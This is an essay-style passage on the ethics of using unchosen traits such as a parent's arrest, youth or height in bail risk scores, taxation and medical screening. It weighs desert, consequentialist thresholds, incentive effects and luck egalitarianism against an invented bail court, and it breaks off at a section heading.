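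Some philosophers have asked whether people can deserve things in advance. Feldman thinks a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission can deserve a medal before setting out. Someone might argue similarly that a man who will commit a burglary next year is already a future burglar, and already deserves punishment for it. But the soldier has volunteered, while the future burglar may not have thought of the crime yet. Even if people could deserve punishment for what they will do, a risk score doesn't identify who will do it. In the invented court, the defendants in the bottom row have the highest risk of missing their hearing, 40%, but 120 of those 200 would attend and so would not deserve punishment.

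The desert argument counts against predictive punishment in general, whether the features are chosen or not. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) makes a related objection: judges now use risk assessment tools to decide what a sentence should be, but the tools were designed to help prison and probation officials decide how to carry it out. The designers of the LSI-R, which gives defendants a point for a relative's criminal record, said it was not meant to "assist in establishing the just penalty". Collins fears that courts will imprison people for "non-culpable, personal characteristics" even when they pose no danger.

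Unlike an unchosen feature, a chosen one can sometimes affect what a person deserves as well as what a model predicts. For example, many judges think a fifth burglary is more blameworthy than a first, because the burglar has ignored four warnings. Others reply that he has already served his time for the first four. A parent's arrest doesn't raise that dispute, since it can lengthen a defendant's sentence only by helping to predict whether he will reoffend.

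### When desert sets only a range

Step 4 doesn't quite follow from the premises. They show that a parent's arrest can't make the burglar deserve extra time, but he might still deserve it for the burglary itself.

Limiting retributivism, a theory associated with the criminologist Norval Morris, relies on this gap. Morris thought that desert is too imprecise to determine an exact sentence. It can only rule out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient, and within the remaining range a judge may consider other aims, including preventing crime. If a burglary deserves two to four years, the judge could give two years to a burglar with a low risk score and four to one with a high score, and neither would get more than he deserves. The American Law Institute took broadly this approach in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code's sentencing provisions, a template for state law. Collins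 reports that the revision also endorsed risk tools.

If the parent's arrest raises the second burglar's sentence from two years to four, he has a complaint that premise 1 doesn't capture. He will spend two more years in prison than the first burglar, who did exactly the same thing. Some philosophers think desert is partly comparative, so equally blameworthy people should get equal punishments. On that view, his sentence is unjust even though four years would not be unjust on its own.

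The answer also depends on why desert gives only a range. If there is no fact about whether a burglary deserves two years or four, the second burglar can't say that he got too much. But if the burglary deserves three years and we have only a range because nobody can tell, his four-year sentence is a year too long, and he serves that year because his parent was arrested. The judge can't use Morris's theory to find out which is the case.

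One possible compromise is to use risk only to reduce sentences. Virginia's guidelines, for instance, recommend alternatives to prison for nonviolent offenders whom the state's tool rates as low risk. This still penalizes people for unchosen features, even though the state presents staying out of prison as a favor. Someone who just misses the low-risk rating because of such a feature goes to prison when he would otherwise have stayed out.

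Limiting retributivism therefore allows a court to use an unchosen feature to pick a sentence within the deserved range only if what one offender deserves doesn't depend on what others receive, and the range doesn't merely reflect our ignorance of the exact sentence deserved. Both assumptions are open to doubt. But if they are false, the same objection applies to chosen features, because two equally blameworthy burglars could also complain if they received different sentences because one had missed a court date.

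### Youth

Age is a harder case for the desert view than a parent's arrest, which doesn't change how serious the burglary was. Youth makes a crime less blameworthy but also makes the offender more likely to commit another.

The US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life without parole for juveniles in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). In both cases, it reasoned that juveniles are less to blame for their crimes. Teenagers are more impulsive and more easily led by their friends, which is a reason to blame them less but also to expect more trouble from them.

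Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, estimated how much age matters to the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, whose formula is secret. They used regression to predict, from facts in public records, the scores that Broward County, Florida, gave 4,020 defendants before trial in 2013 and 2014. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the scores. This means that guessing each score from the defendant's age would produce about 57% less squared error than guessing the average every time.

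| What the regression included | Share of variation in the violent score explained |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | About 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors | 72% |

Age still added 48 percentage points to what the other six factors explained, while none of those factors added more than five. For the general reoffending score, age explained 27% alone and added 23 points to the rest. These figures measure how much age affects the score, not how well it predicts crime. Some of age's apparent influence may come from things missing from the data, such as unemployment, which is more common among the young. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, because young people get higher scores either way.

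Other instruments also count youth heavily. Virginia's worksheet for fraud and larceny gives an 18-year-old 21 more points than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, while three or more adult felony convictions add only 15.

The two researchers imagine two defendants. James is 18, is charged with marijuana possession and has once failed to appear in court. Carl is 40, is charged with aggravated assault and has been to prison, with convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The researchers think James and Carl could well get the same COMPAS score for violence. A judge who sees only "high risk" may then think worse of James's character, even though being 18 is nothing to be ashamed of. They hold that youth may lower blame and raise predicted risk in the same case, but must never raise blame. As a remedy, they propose that the tool list the three factors that contributed most to each score.

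That would help a judge who had confused risk with blame, but it wouldn't help James if the judge understood the score and still gave him a longer sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin suggest that a system based mainly on retribution might have to forbid this, while one that also aims to prevent crime might allow it. Under limiting retributivism, blame sets a range of deserved sentences, and risk can determine the sentence within that range. Suppose an adult deserves two to four years for a burglary, and an 18-year-old, who is less to blame, deserves one and a half to three. A low-risk 40-year-old may then get two years and a high-risk 18-year-old three. The 18-year-old's youth protects him from a four-year sentence, but he still serves a year more than someone who was more to blame for the same crime.

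Courts seem divided over how to treat older offenders. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, of which 40% found longer sentences for older offenders and 57% found shorter ones. The differences were smaller in studies that controlled better for other factors.

A difficult family background can also be used for or against a defendant. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned a 16-year-old's death sentence because the trial judge had refused to consider his violent upbringing as a reason for mercy. Some risk tools count similar experiences against the defendant. A desert theorist can accept the first use and reject the second, because a bad childhood may reduce the punishment someone deserves but can't increase it.

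### Prevention without punishment

The invented court is deciding bail, not sentencing anyone. It penalizes the 200 but would deny that it is punishing them. The Supreme Court took the same view in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), holding that detaining dangerous defendants before trial is regulation, not punishment. If that is right, premise 1 doesn't apply to bail, and the invented court can admit that none of the 200 deserves to be in jail.

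This may seem too easy, since a jail cell is the same before and after a conviction. Courts also commonly subtract the days someone spent in jail before trial from any later prison sentence, which makes little sense if those days had nothing to do with punishment. Feinberg thought that people most basically deserve attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve treatment as a way of expressing those attitudes. This suggests that detention becomes punishment when it also expresses condemnation. A court could try to avoid condemning anyone, but a label like "high risk" often reads as a judgment of character, as Stevenson and Slobogin warn. Neighbors and employers also may not ask whether someone was jailed as punishment.

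Defenders of preventive detention often compare it to quarantine. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without getting sick. Health officials isolated her in 1907, though she had not chosen to be a carrier. They released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking for people, but found her cooking again in 1915 and isolated her until she died in 1938. She was arguably to blame the second time, but the first isolation could only have been justified by the danger she posed. Officials also quarantine people without being certain they are infected. During the Covid pandemic, governments told people to stay home because someone in their household was infected. Sharing a home with a sick relative is about as unchosen as having a parent who was arrested, and most of the people told to stay home for this reason turned out not to have the virus.

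The quarantine analogy supports using unchosen features, but only under conditions that the invented court doesn't meet. Health officials are supposed to use the least restrictive measure that works, and most people who quarantine do so at home for a week or two. Quarantine may prevent someone's death, whereas the court is preventing a missed hearing and hasn't tried a reminder or a ride. A virus also spreads regardless of what its carrier decides, whereas a defendant usually chooses to miss a hearing. Some philosophers think that jailing people for a predicted decision denies their autonomy.

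Quarantine also suggests that society owes something to the people it confines. They carry a burden for everyone else's benefit through no fault of their own, much like Feldman's diners, so they may deserve compensation even if the court was right to hold them. German law pays people whom a court held before trial and later acquitted. In the United States, they usually get nothing. The invented court would have to pay all 200, because nobody can tell which 160 would have come to their hearings. If it held each of them for 30 days and paid $100 a day, the bill would be $600,000, or $15,000 for each of the 40 missed hearings it prevented. A county that balks at that price has been relying on the defendants to pay it. (Paying would not make every detention fair, of course. A court can't buy the right to jail people it could have sent a text message.)

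The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that if no one deserves prison, fairness requires the state to make confinement so pleasant that it stops deterring crime. This is a serious objection to replacing punishment with quarantine, but it matters less for bail, whose purpose is to get people to court.

When a life insurer charges a woman more because her father has Huntington's disease, it does so because it expects her policy to cost more, not because it thinks she deserves to pay more. She has only a weak argument from desert against the insurer, although she may deserve help. Feinberg thought that people deserve unequal incomes only as compensation. Garbage collectors, for example, deserve extra pay for their unpleasant work insofar as they do it because of bad luck or a lack of better options. By the same reasoning, the woman might deserve extra money because of her father's illness. But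 that doesn't show who should provide it, and the insurer's other customers aren't an obvious choice.

Child protection is similar to quarantine in one way. A mother with a serious mental illness doesn't deserve to lose her child, but a judge who has good evidence that the child is in danger still can't leave the child there. The judge can say that the purpose is to protect the child, not to punish the mother. As with quarantine, that purpose justifies only as much intervention as the danger requires, and the agency must first try something less drastic, such as help at home. The case is harder than quarantine because removal may also harm the child, whom the agency is supposed to be protecting.

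### Does anyone deserve anything?

Philosophers such as Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso want the criminal justice system to work more like quarantine, because they think no one has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. If they are right, the desert argument can't distinguish chosen features from unchosen ones. The invented court shows why someone might agree with them. Defendants there who have an arrested parent are three times as likely as the others to have missed a court date. If their parents' troubles helped cause those missed dates, the defendants' own conduct is partly due to what luck egalitarians call brute luck.

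The best-known argument of this kind comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wrote that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of native endowments", and that people can't take full credit for a character that makes them work hard, since it depends on their family and circumstances. Rawls was discussing income, but others have turned the passage into a general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out without attributing it to him. According to this argument, everything that might make people deserving comes from their genes, upbringing and surroundings. They aren't responsible for those, so they aren't responsible for what comes from them, and they deserve nothing. Another version adds that you can deserve something on some basis only if you deserve the basis too. The cellist Rostropovich would then deserve praise for his talent only if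 he had deserved to be born with it.

Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the foundations of desert don't have to be deserved themselves, "all the way down". George Sher agreed in *Desert* (1987), noting that nobody deserves to have been born or to live on a planet where people can survive. If deserving something required deserving everything that made it possible, no one could deserve anything. Schmidtz, in *How to Deserve* (2008), calls the stricter view a "big bang" theory because it traces every achievement back to something the person didn't do. Schmidtz thinks luck rules out desert only when luck is the only factor, so a hard worker who was lucky to have good parents can still be deserving because she also did the work.

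Rawls may not have believed that people must deserve whatever makes them deserving. Scanlon, in *Giving Desert Its Due*, reads the passage as saying only that people don't deserve a special reward because their abilities are scarce. Greenblum, in *Distributive and Retributive Desert in Rawls*, also denies that Rawls held this view. Rawls treated punishment differently from income, writing that in a reasonably just society the people whom courts punish have usually done something wrong. Michael Sandel and other critics objected that this was inconsistent, since an undeserved character could lead to crime as well as to wealth. Greenblum accepts that Rawls's principles leave no role for desert in setting punishments either, but sees this as a strength, because people can still blame a criminal without using blame to decide the sentence.

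The replies by Nozick and Sher don't help the invented court. They reject the demand that people deserve whatever makes them deserving, but premise 2 is that punishment must be for the person's own conduct. Being responsible for something is different from deserving it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is responsible for his death but doesn't deserve it. A burglar with a bad childhood still committed the burglary, even if he deserves less punishment because of that childhood. The defendants in the second row did nothing to get their parents arrested, so in Schmidtz's terms they are merely unlucky.

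Nozick also gave Rawls a reply that doesn't rely on desert. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that a person born strong doesn't deserve that strength but is entitled to it, because having it violates nobody's rights. An insurer's healthier customers might say the same about their lower premiums. They did nothing to deserve healthy parents, but they may not owe anyone else the money they save. In the bail court, the reply favors the defendants, because people who haven't been convicted of a crime are entitled to their freedom unless the court has a good enough reason to take it away. The 200 therefore don't have to show that they deserve to go home.

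## Does using such features lead to better results?

A court needs some other reason to jail people who don't deserve it, and a consequentialist would look for one in the results. Jailing the 200 prevents 40 missed hearings. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a stay in jail is compared with a missed hearing.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let C be the loss from detaining one defendant, including the harm to the defendant and their family, and let L be the loss when a defendant fails to appear. If the court releases someone whose risk of failing to appear is p, the expected loss is p × L. If it detains them, the loss is C whether or not they would have appeared. Detention therefore has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is above the threshold C/L.

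Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, derive the same rule for violent crime by released defendants. They measure the harm of a detention in crimes prevented, which makes L equal to 1, and call that harm c. Each detention then adds p − c to the total benefit, so the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above c and nobody whose risk is below it. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad, and detention as equally bad for everyone. They say that the mathematics would still work without either assumption, but that the harm in individual cases is hard to estimate in practice.

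The invented court's 15% threshold means it treats a detention as 0.15 times as bad as a missed hearing. Without data on a parent's arrest, its model would use only whether a defendant had missed an earlier date. The 700 people who hadn't would all get an estimate of about 12.9%, and the court would release them. Adding the parent's arrest splits them into 500 people at 10% and 200 at 20%, and the court detains the 200, though 160 of them would have appeared. The detentions do as much harm as 200 × 0.15 = 30 missed hearings and prevent 40, so the net gain is equivalent to preventing 10 missed hearings.

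The result reverses if detention is harmful enough. If a detention is really a quarter as bad as a missed hearing, the 200 detentions do as much harm as 50 missed hearings but prevent only 40, a net loss equivalent to 10 missed hearings. The detentions break even when each is 0.20 times as bad as a missed hearing, which equals the group's risk of missing one. But a court that knew the true harm of detention would raise its threshold to 25% and release the 200, so the loss comes from the wrong threshold rather than the feature.

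In this calculation, an accurate feature can never make the expected results worse if the court sets the threshold correctly, and sometimes it gets people out of jail:

| Cost of a detention, in missed hearings | Detained without the parent's arrest | Detained with it | Gain from using it, in missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 300 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
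| 0.35 | 300 | 200 | 5 |

If a court jails defendants whose risk exceeds 12% and knows nothing about their parents, it will jail everyone, because even those with clean records have an average risk of 12.9%. Knowing about parents lets it release 500 of them. So refusing to use an unchosen feature isn't always more lenient.

### How bad is a month in jail?

The best evidence on the harm of detention suggests that the invented court misjudges it badly. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine being both a detainee and a crime victim, and to say how much jail time would be as bad as a given crime. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as being burgled, three days as bad as being robbed, and a month as bad as suffering an aggravated assault. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave answers similar to everyone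 else's.

If the invented court holds people for 30 days, its 15% threshold makes sense only if a missed hearing is nearly seven times as bad as an aggravated assault. That is hard to believe of most missed hearings, though it may be plausible when a murder suspect flees the country. The survey covered crime rather than flight, and it left out burdens on the public, such as wasted court time, which favors detention, and jail budgets, which weigh against it. Even so, these omissions would have to matter enormously to justify the 15% threshold.

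Stevenson and Mayson conclude that existing risk tools can't identify anyone dangerous enough to detain on these terms. In one study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Yet American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts quietly give a detainee's welfare less weight than a victim's. A consequentialist who counts everyone equally can't do this, and it is also hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

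The calculation also compares jail only with doing nothing. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a California public defender to get text message reminders or none. Courts issued warrants for missed dates against 12.1% of the clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them, a drop of about a fifth. Reminders also reduced the share jailed over a missed date from 6.6% to 5.2%. If reminders cut missed hearings among the 200 by a fifth, 32 people would fail to appear instead of 40. Even by the court's implausibly low estimate of the harm of jail, jailing the 200 would then prevent 32 missed hearings while doing as much harm as 30, so the net gain would shrink from 10 to 2.

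### Features that nobody can change on purpose

Economists have an argument that when the benefits of using a feature outweigh the harms, an unchosen feature is better than a chosen one, because people can't change their behavior to get rid of it.

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1978 that using such features can improve welfare payments, in a paper reprinted as *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). Suppose a government has $10 million for a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom are badly disabled. Sharing the money equally gives everyone $1,000, which is too little for those who need it. Paying only people with low earnings gives them more, but the government must then withdraw the payment as their earnings rise, which discourages work. If the government "tags" the disabled people and pays each of them $10,000, it can let them keep the money whatever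 they earn. Tags identify groups that are needy on average, and they work best when people can't easily join or leave the group.

*The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl 2009) argues that this reasoning leads to a tax on height, a conclusion most people find ridiculous. A utilitarian government would like to tax people with high earning power and give to those with low earning power, since an extra dollar does more good for the poor. But it can observe only income, not earning power, and if it taxes income heavily, people work less. Height helps predict earning power and is easy to observe, and adults can't change it to avoid a tax.

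Height also predicts wages. Among 1,738 white American men in their thirties, those over 72 inches tall earned an average of $17.28 an hour, those between 70 and 72 inches earned $16.74, and those under 70 inches earned $14.84. Mankiw and Weinzierl used these wages in a standard model to calculate the best income tax. Under that tax, a tall man earning $50,000 pays about $4,500 more than a short man earning the same. On average, tall men pay about 7% of their income in tax, and short men receive a transfer worth more than 13% of theirs. The gain in total welfare is equivalent to 0.19% of national income, or about $24 billion in 2008.

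The model relies on the correlation between men's height and their earnings, whatever its cause, just as a risk score relies on correlations. One group of researchers attributes the correlation to the confidence that tall teenagers acquire, and another to early nutrition, which affects both height and cognitive ability. The two economists avoid using race and gender because of the history of discrimination, but they suggest that genes could one day be "the ideal tag".

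"The Optimal Taxation of Height" leaves readers to decide whether to accept the height tax or reject the theory that implies it. One reason to reject the theory is that people with the same earning power should pay the same tax. A tall man with a poorly paid job might fairly ask why he should pay extra because other tall men earn well. The 160 jailed defendants who would have come to court could make the same complaint, since the court releases the 450 people in the top row who would also have come. The economist Louis Kaplow asks in reply why a society should give up gains for its average member to preserve equal treatment within an arbitrarily defined group. That is a fair question about taxes, but "people who would have come to court" doesn't seem like an arbitrary group when a court is deciding whom to jail.

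Governments make little use of tagging even though the standard theory strongly recommends it, as Weinzierl (2012) notes in *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?* He suggests that people also want taxes to impose an equal sacrifice on everyone. Gelbach and Pritchett, in *Does more for the poor mean less for the poor?*, question whether targeting by tags is politically viable, since voters who can never qualify for a benefit have less reason to pay for it.

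More importantly, only half of the argument for tagging applies to the invented court. The height tax uses a feature that people can't change, and it also moves money from people with better prospects to people with worse ones. The court uses a feature that people can't change, but it penalizes people whose parents were arrested, who have probably had harder lives already. A utilitarian who used a parent's arrest as a tag would most naturally use it to send help.

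Computer scientists have reached a similar view of unalterable features through strategic classification, the study of how people change their features to get a better decision. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) gives the example of students who take easier courses to raise their grades, which makes them look better to a college without making them better students. Loan applicants may also open or close accounts to improve their credit scores. According to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), decision-makers may hide their formula to prevent this, but applicants will still try to guess it. A court that relies on parents' arrests can publish its formula without this concern, because defendants can't change whether their parents were arrested.

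Gaming can be unfair as well as misleading. Researchers commonly assume that it is harder for some groups than for others, as *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) does. If a bail court gave credit for a letter from an employer, defendants with relatives in business would soon have letters. Defendants can't game their family history this way because they can't change it.

People can still lie about features they did not choose. Tools like COMPAS use defendants' answers to questions about their relatives, and a defendant who knows that a "yes" will count against him has a strong reason to say "no". A feature is safe from gaming only if the record of it is also hard to falsify, and a police database is much harder for a defendant to falsify than an interview answer.

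When people change their features to get a better decision, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls the change gaming if it affects only the decision and improvement if it also affects the outcome. Someone who takes a training course to get a job may become better at the job, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives the example of financial discipline, which may make borrowers more likely to repay. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) sorts features into "immutable" ones such as age, "improvable" ones such as education, and "manipulable" ones that people can change without affecting the outcome. People can't game an immutable feature, but using it doesn't encourage them to improve either.

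### Penalties that good conduct can't avoid

Worse, penalizing people for an unchosen feature can weaken their incentive to behave well. Suppose defendants in the invented court know the rules, and one of them is deciding whether to attend a hearing next week. Missing it will count against her if she is ever arrested again.

Under the 15% threshold, this matters a great deal to a defendant whose parents have no record. With a clean record she would go home after a second arrest, and with a missed date she would go to jail. But a defendant with an arrested parent would go to jail either way. The court has already spent its threat on something he can't change, so keeping his court date gains him nothing at the next arrest. With a 25% threshold, or with no information about parents, both defendants would have the same reason to attend. (A 35% threshold moves the problem to the other group. Someone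 whose parents have no record would then go home even after missing a date.)

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, people choose whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees imperfect evidence of what each person did. A crime brings a reward r, a finding of guilt costs k, and staying honest is worth w. These amounts vary from person to person, and they may tend to be different in different groups, for instance because one group has fewer legal jobs. A person commits the crime if

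r − k × P(found guilty if guilty) ≥ w − k × P(found guilty if innocent).

Rearranging gives

P(found guilty if guilty) − P(found guilty if innocent) ≤ (r − w)/k.

Jung and colleagues call the left side the disincentive to commit crime. It measures how much a person's own conduct changes their chance of punishment. Punishing more innocent people lowers it, as does letting more guilty people go.

The court can't change anyone's job prospects, so it minimizes crime by making the disincentive as large as possible in every group. Punishing people when the evidence has a certain strength raises the disincentive by the share of guilty people who produce such evidence, minus the share of innocent people who do. The court should therefore punish exactly when the evidence is more common among the guilty than among the innocent. Comparing these shares doesn't involve the group's crime rate. If the shares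 are the same in both groups, the best rule applies the same standard of evidence to both, and both have the same rate of wrongful punishment and the same rate of wrongful acquittal.

If a court applies a single threshold for estimated risk, members of a group with more crime are punished on weaker evidence, because the estimate combines the evidence with the group's crime rate. That makes sense if the court only aims to classify people correctly and their conduct is already fixed, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume. If conduct responds to the rule, adding the group's crime rate makes the court better informed about each person but gives people less control over what happens to them.

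This conclusion differs from the argument for tagging because the two policies have different aims. A government taxes people to raise money and wants them to keep working as before, so a feature they can't change in response is ideal. A court threatens people with jail partly to change their behavior. If the invented court detained people only to keep them available for trial, and nobody adjusted their behavior to its rules, the reasoning of Jung and colleagues wouldn't apply.

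The lost incentive might not matter much, but that is an empirical question. The court's net gain was worth 10 missed hearings. Of its 1,000 defendants, 400 have an arrested parent, so the gain disappears if the lost incentive leads more than 10 of them, or 2.5%, to miss a hearing they would otherwise have attended. That isn't many people, but the incentive only affects defendants who know the scoring rules and think ahead to a possible second arrest. The success of text message reminders suggests that a fair number of people miss court because they forget or misunderstand the date, not because they weighed the incentives.

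The model also assumes that the court considers only the crime rate, not the suffering of the people it punishes. The result still holds if police inspect some groups more than others, as long as it is applied to the people they inspect. But if evidence is more reliable for one group, the best rule generally has unequal error rates. For example, a court with perfect evidence about only one group would make no mistakes about that group but some about the other.

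Although a defendant can't affect his parent's record, the penalty might lead parents to avoid crime to protect their children from harsher treatment. A consequentialist would have to count that in the penalty's favor, and could object to the practice only if it didn't work. The Supreme Court doubted in the Weber case that it does, and was probably right, because a parent would have to worry about a bail formula that might apply to a child 20 years later.

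### One decision or a rule for everyone

The argument from incentives depends on judging rules rather than single decisions. By the time a defendant is in court, the judge can't change whether he kept his earlier court dates. A judge who looks only at this defendant does better by using the information that his parent was arrested, but if every judge uses such information, more defendants may miss hearings. Teachers face the same problem with late homework. Accepting it does some good each time, but if a teacher always accepts it, students hand in less homework on time.

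Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognize this limit and call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of a decision rule. Jung and colleagues assume that the court commits to a rule in advance, and they describe the best rule as a promise to ignore group membership even when it would be informative.

Act consequentialists, who judge each decision separately, think it is irrational to keep such a promise when breaking it would do more good. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship". A judge who agreed with Smart would find the promise hard to keep. The problem is smaller for whoever designs a predictive model, because choosing its formula is a single act that settles thousands of later decisions. Even an act consequentialist should count the effects on all of them.

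A promise affects behavior only if people know about it. Defendants can look up how a missed court date affects their score on the Public Safety Assessment, but not on COMPAS. Keeping the scoring rules secret prevents gaming, but it also prevents people from learning which kinds of good conduct would help them.

### What the court stops learning

A rule also affects the data the court will use later. CCC warns of feedback loops, in which an algorithm's decisions produce the data for training its next version and so reinforce old inequities. Suppose the county improves its bus service, and the true risk of the 200 falls from 20% to 12%. The court should now release people like them. But it has been jailing everyone in that group, so its data on whether they return for hearings all date from before the bus service improved, and the model will go on estimating 20%.

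Wrongly releasing a group is easier to correct than wrongly detaining one, because missed hearings soon reveal the error. One remedy for wrongful detention comes from research on credit scoring, which CCC mentions. The lender approves everyone with a good score, plus a random selection of those without one, to see whether they repay. A bail court could similarly release a random few of the 200 to see whether they attend their hearings. It would be odd, though, to tell the rest that they are in jail because they weren't randomly selected.

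Another feedback loop involves families. If someone loses his job because he was jailed and later gets into trouble again, his children become more likely to have a parent with a long arrest record. Police can add to this by patrolling more heavily where a model predicts crime, since they will then record more arrests there. In both cases the feature becomes more common partly because officials acted on it, and the resulting data appear to justify what they did.

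People may also stop trusting a court that holds their parents against them, and may be less willing to report crimes, give evidence or answer questions truthfully. Economists have studied a similar effect in education and work, where people who don't expect fair treatment have less reason to acquire skills. These harms are real but hard to measure, so it is easy to overstate or understate them to suit an argument. Even small harms would matter here, because the invented court's gain is worth only 10 missed hearings.

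### Family history in medicine

Doctors routinely use features their patients did not choose, and hardly anyone objects to a doctor asking whether a patient's mother had cancer. People with a family history of some cancers are more likely to get them, so doctors often screen those patients earlier or more frequently. Cancer screening is probably the strongest case for using such features.

The same reasoning applies to medical screening as to the bail court. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues explain that doctors should set the threshold for screening at the risk where its expected benefits equal its expected harms, which include anxiety, time off work and unnecessary biopsies. For lung cancer, they use a recommended threshold of 2%. On balance, a scan is expected to help patients above that threshold and harm those below it.

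Leaving out a predictive feature harms patients on both sides of the threshold. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows this for diabetes, using survey data on 18,000 American adults and a screening threshold of 1.5% risk. A model that uses only age and body mass index estimates a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15% and recommends against screening, but nearly 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. The same model estimates a slim 40-year-old white patient's risk at 1.9% and recommends screening, when the true figure is 1.3%. Without information on race, about 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one that wasn't worth the trouble.

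Clinics don't record family history equally well for everyone. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two health systems. In Utah, 42.8% of white patients and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on file. At NYU Langone in New York, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in relatives' health, but Black patients were also less likely to have family history of any kind on file, as were men and Spanish speakers in Utah. The researchers were preparing to use software that searches these records for people who should get genetic counseling, but it can't identify people whose family history isn't recorded.

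In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) measured how adjusting for race affects predictions. They tracked colorectal cancer cases among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of them patients of community health centers.

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history of colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
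| Didn't know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed the cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for a reported family history | 0.98 | 1.74 |

Black participants got cancer slightly more often than white participants but reported less of it in their families. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants but did not predict cancer among Black participants. The most likely explanation is that many Black participants had a family history that went unreported because no doctor had asked about it or their relatives had never been diagnosed. Reporting no family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants.

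A model that ignored race gave everyone the same odds ratio for family history, 1.26, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' overall risk. When Zink and colleagues let the model use race, Black participants' share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. They made up 69.1% of the whole sample, so they went from being underrepresented in the high-risk half to being overrepresented. The AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so overall accuracy again barely reflected a large change in who was rated high-risk.

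This result somewhat complicates the case for keeping unchosen features to a minimum, because the model needed a second one to correct for poor data on the first, family history. Recording family history properly would be better, but patients who need screening now can't wait for that.

Patients lose out when their family's medical record is too thin, but defendants can lose out when their family's arrest record is too long. Where police make more arrests for the same conduct, more defendants will have a parent with an arrest record, and the record will be weaker evidence about the parent.

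### Does it matter who benefits?

The formula gives the same weight to a benefit no matter who receives it, so a consequentialist can't say that screening is acceptable simply because it helps the person with the feature, or that detention is wrong simply because it hurts him. But who benefits still affects the numbers that go into the formula.

A patient gets the benefit of screening and bears most of its burdens. If the model overestimates the benefit or doesn't account for how much she dreads a colonoscopy, she can correct the mistake by refusing. A defendant can't refuse a night in jail, and the court decides how bad that night would be for him. Because the benefit goes to other people, nobody with power over the decision has much reason to notice if the court has underestimated the harm to him. The survey on jail suggests that it may well have underestimated it.

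When help is scarce, giving it to one person can leave another worse off. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) considers how a public defender might allocate free rides to court. The simplest method gives them to the clients for whom a ride does the most good per dollar. These aren't necessarily the clients at highest risk of missing court, because someone who would miss the hearing even with a ride gains nothing from one. So the arrest of a client's parent would be a good reason to offer a ride only if it helped predict who needed one.

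Distance matters too, because long rides cost more. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city like Boston, where Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse. With a budget of $10,000, the plan that produced the most court appearances got an extra 730 people to their hearings and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. A plan that gave them half the rides got an extra 710 people to court. The researchers think there is no single correct choice between these plans. A strict consequentialist who cared only about attendance would have to choose the first plan, but one who also thought it bad to pass over the people who live farthest away could accept 20 more missed hearings.

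Whether people will disclose a feature also depends on how others use it. A patient has good reason to tell her doctor that her father had Huntington's disease if it leads only to better care. But if a life insurer can read her medical record and charge her more, she may keep quiet, and her doctor loses the information too. People avoided genetic tests for a similar reason before Congress acted in 2008. A consequentialist therefore has reason to stop insurers from using family medical history, even if every premium would be accurate, because the harm to medicine could be greater than the gain to the insurers' other customers.

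## What does luck egalitarianism require?

At the 15% threshold, the invented court jails the 200 defendants in the second row and releases the 500 in the top row. The two groups differ only in their parents, so this is a very clear case of people being worse off through bad luck. But luck egalitarianism is a theory about how people's lives should compare, and getting from that to a rule about which features a model may use takes several more steps.

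### From Rawls to Arneson

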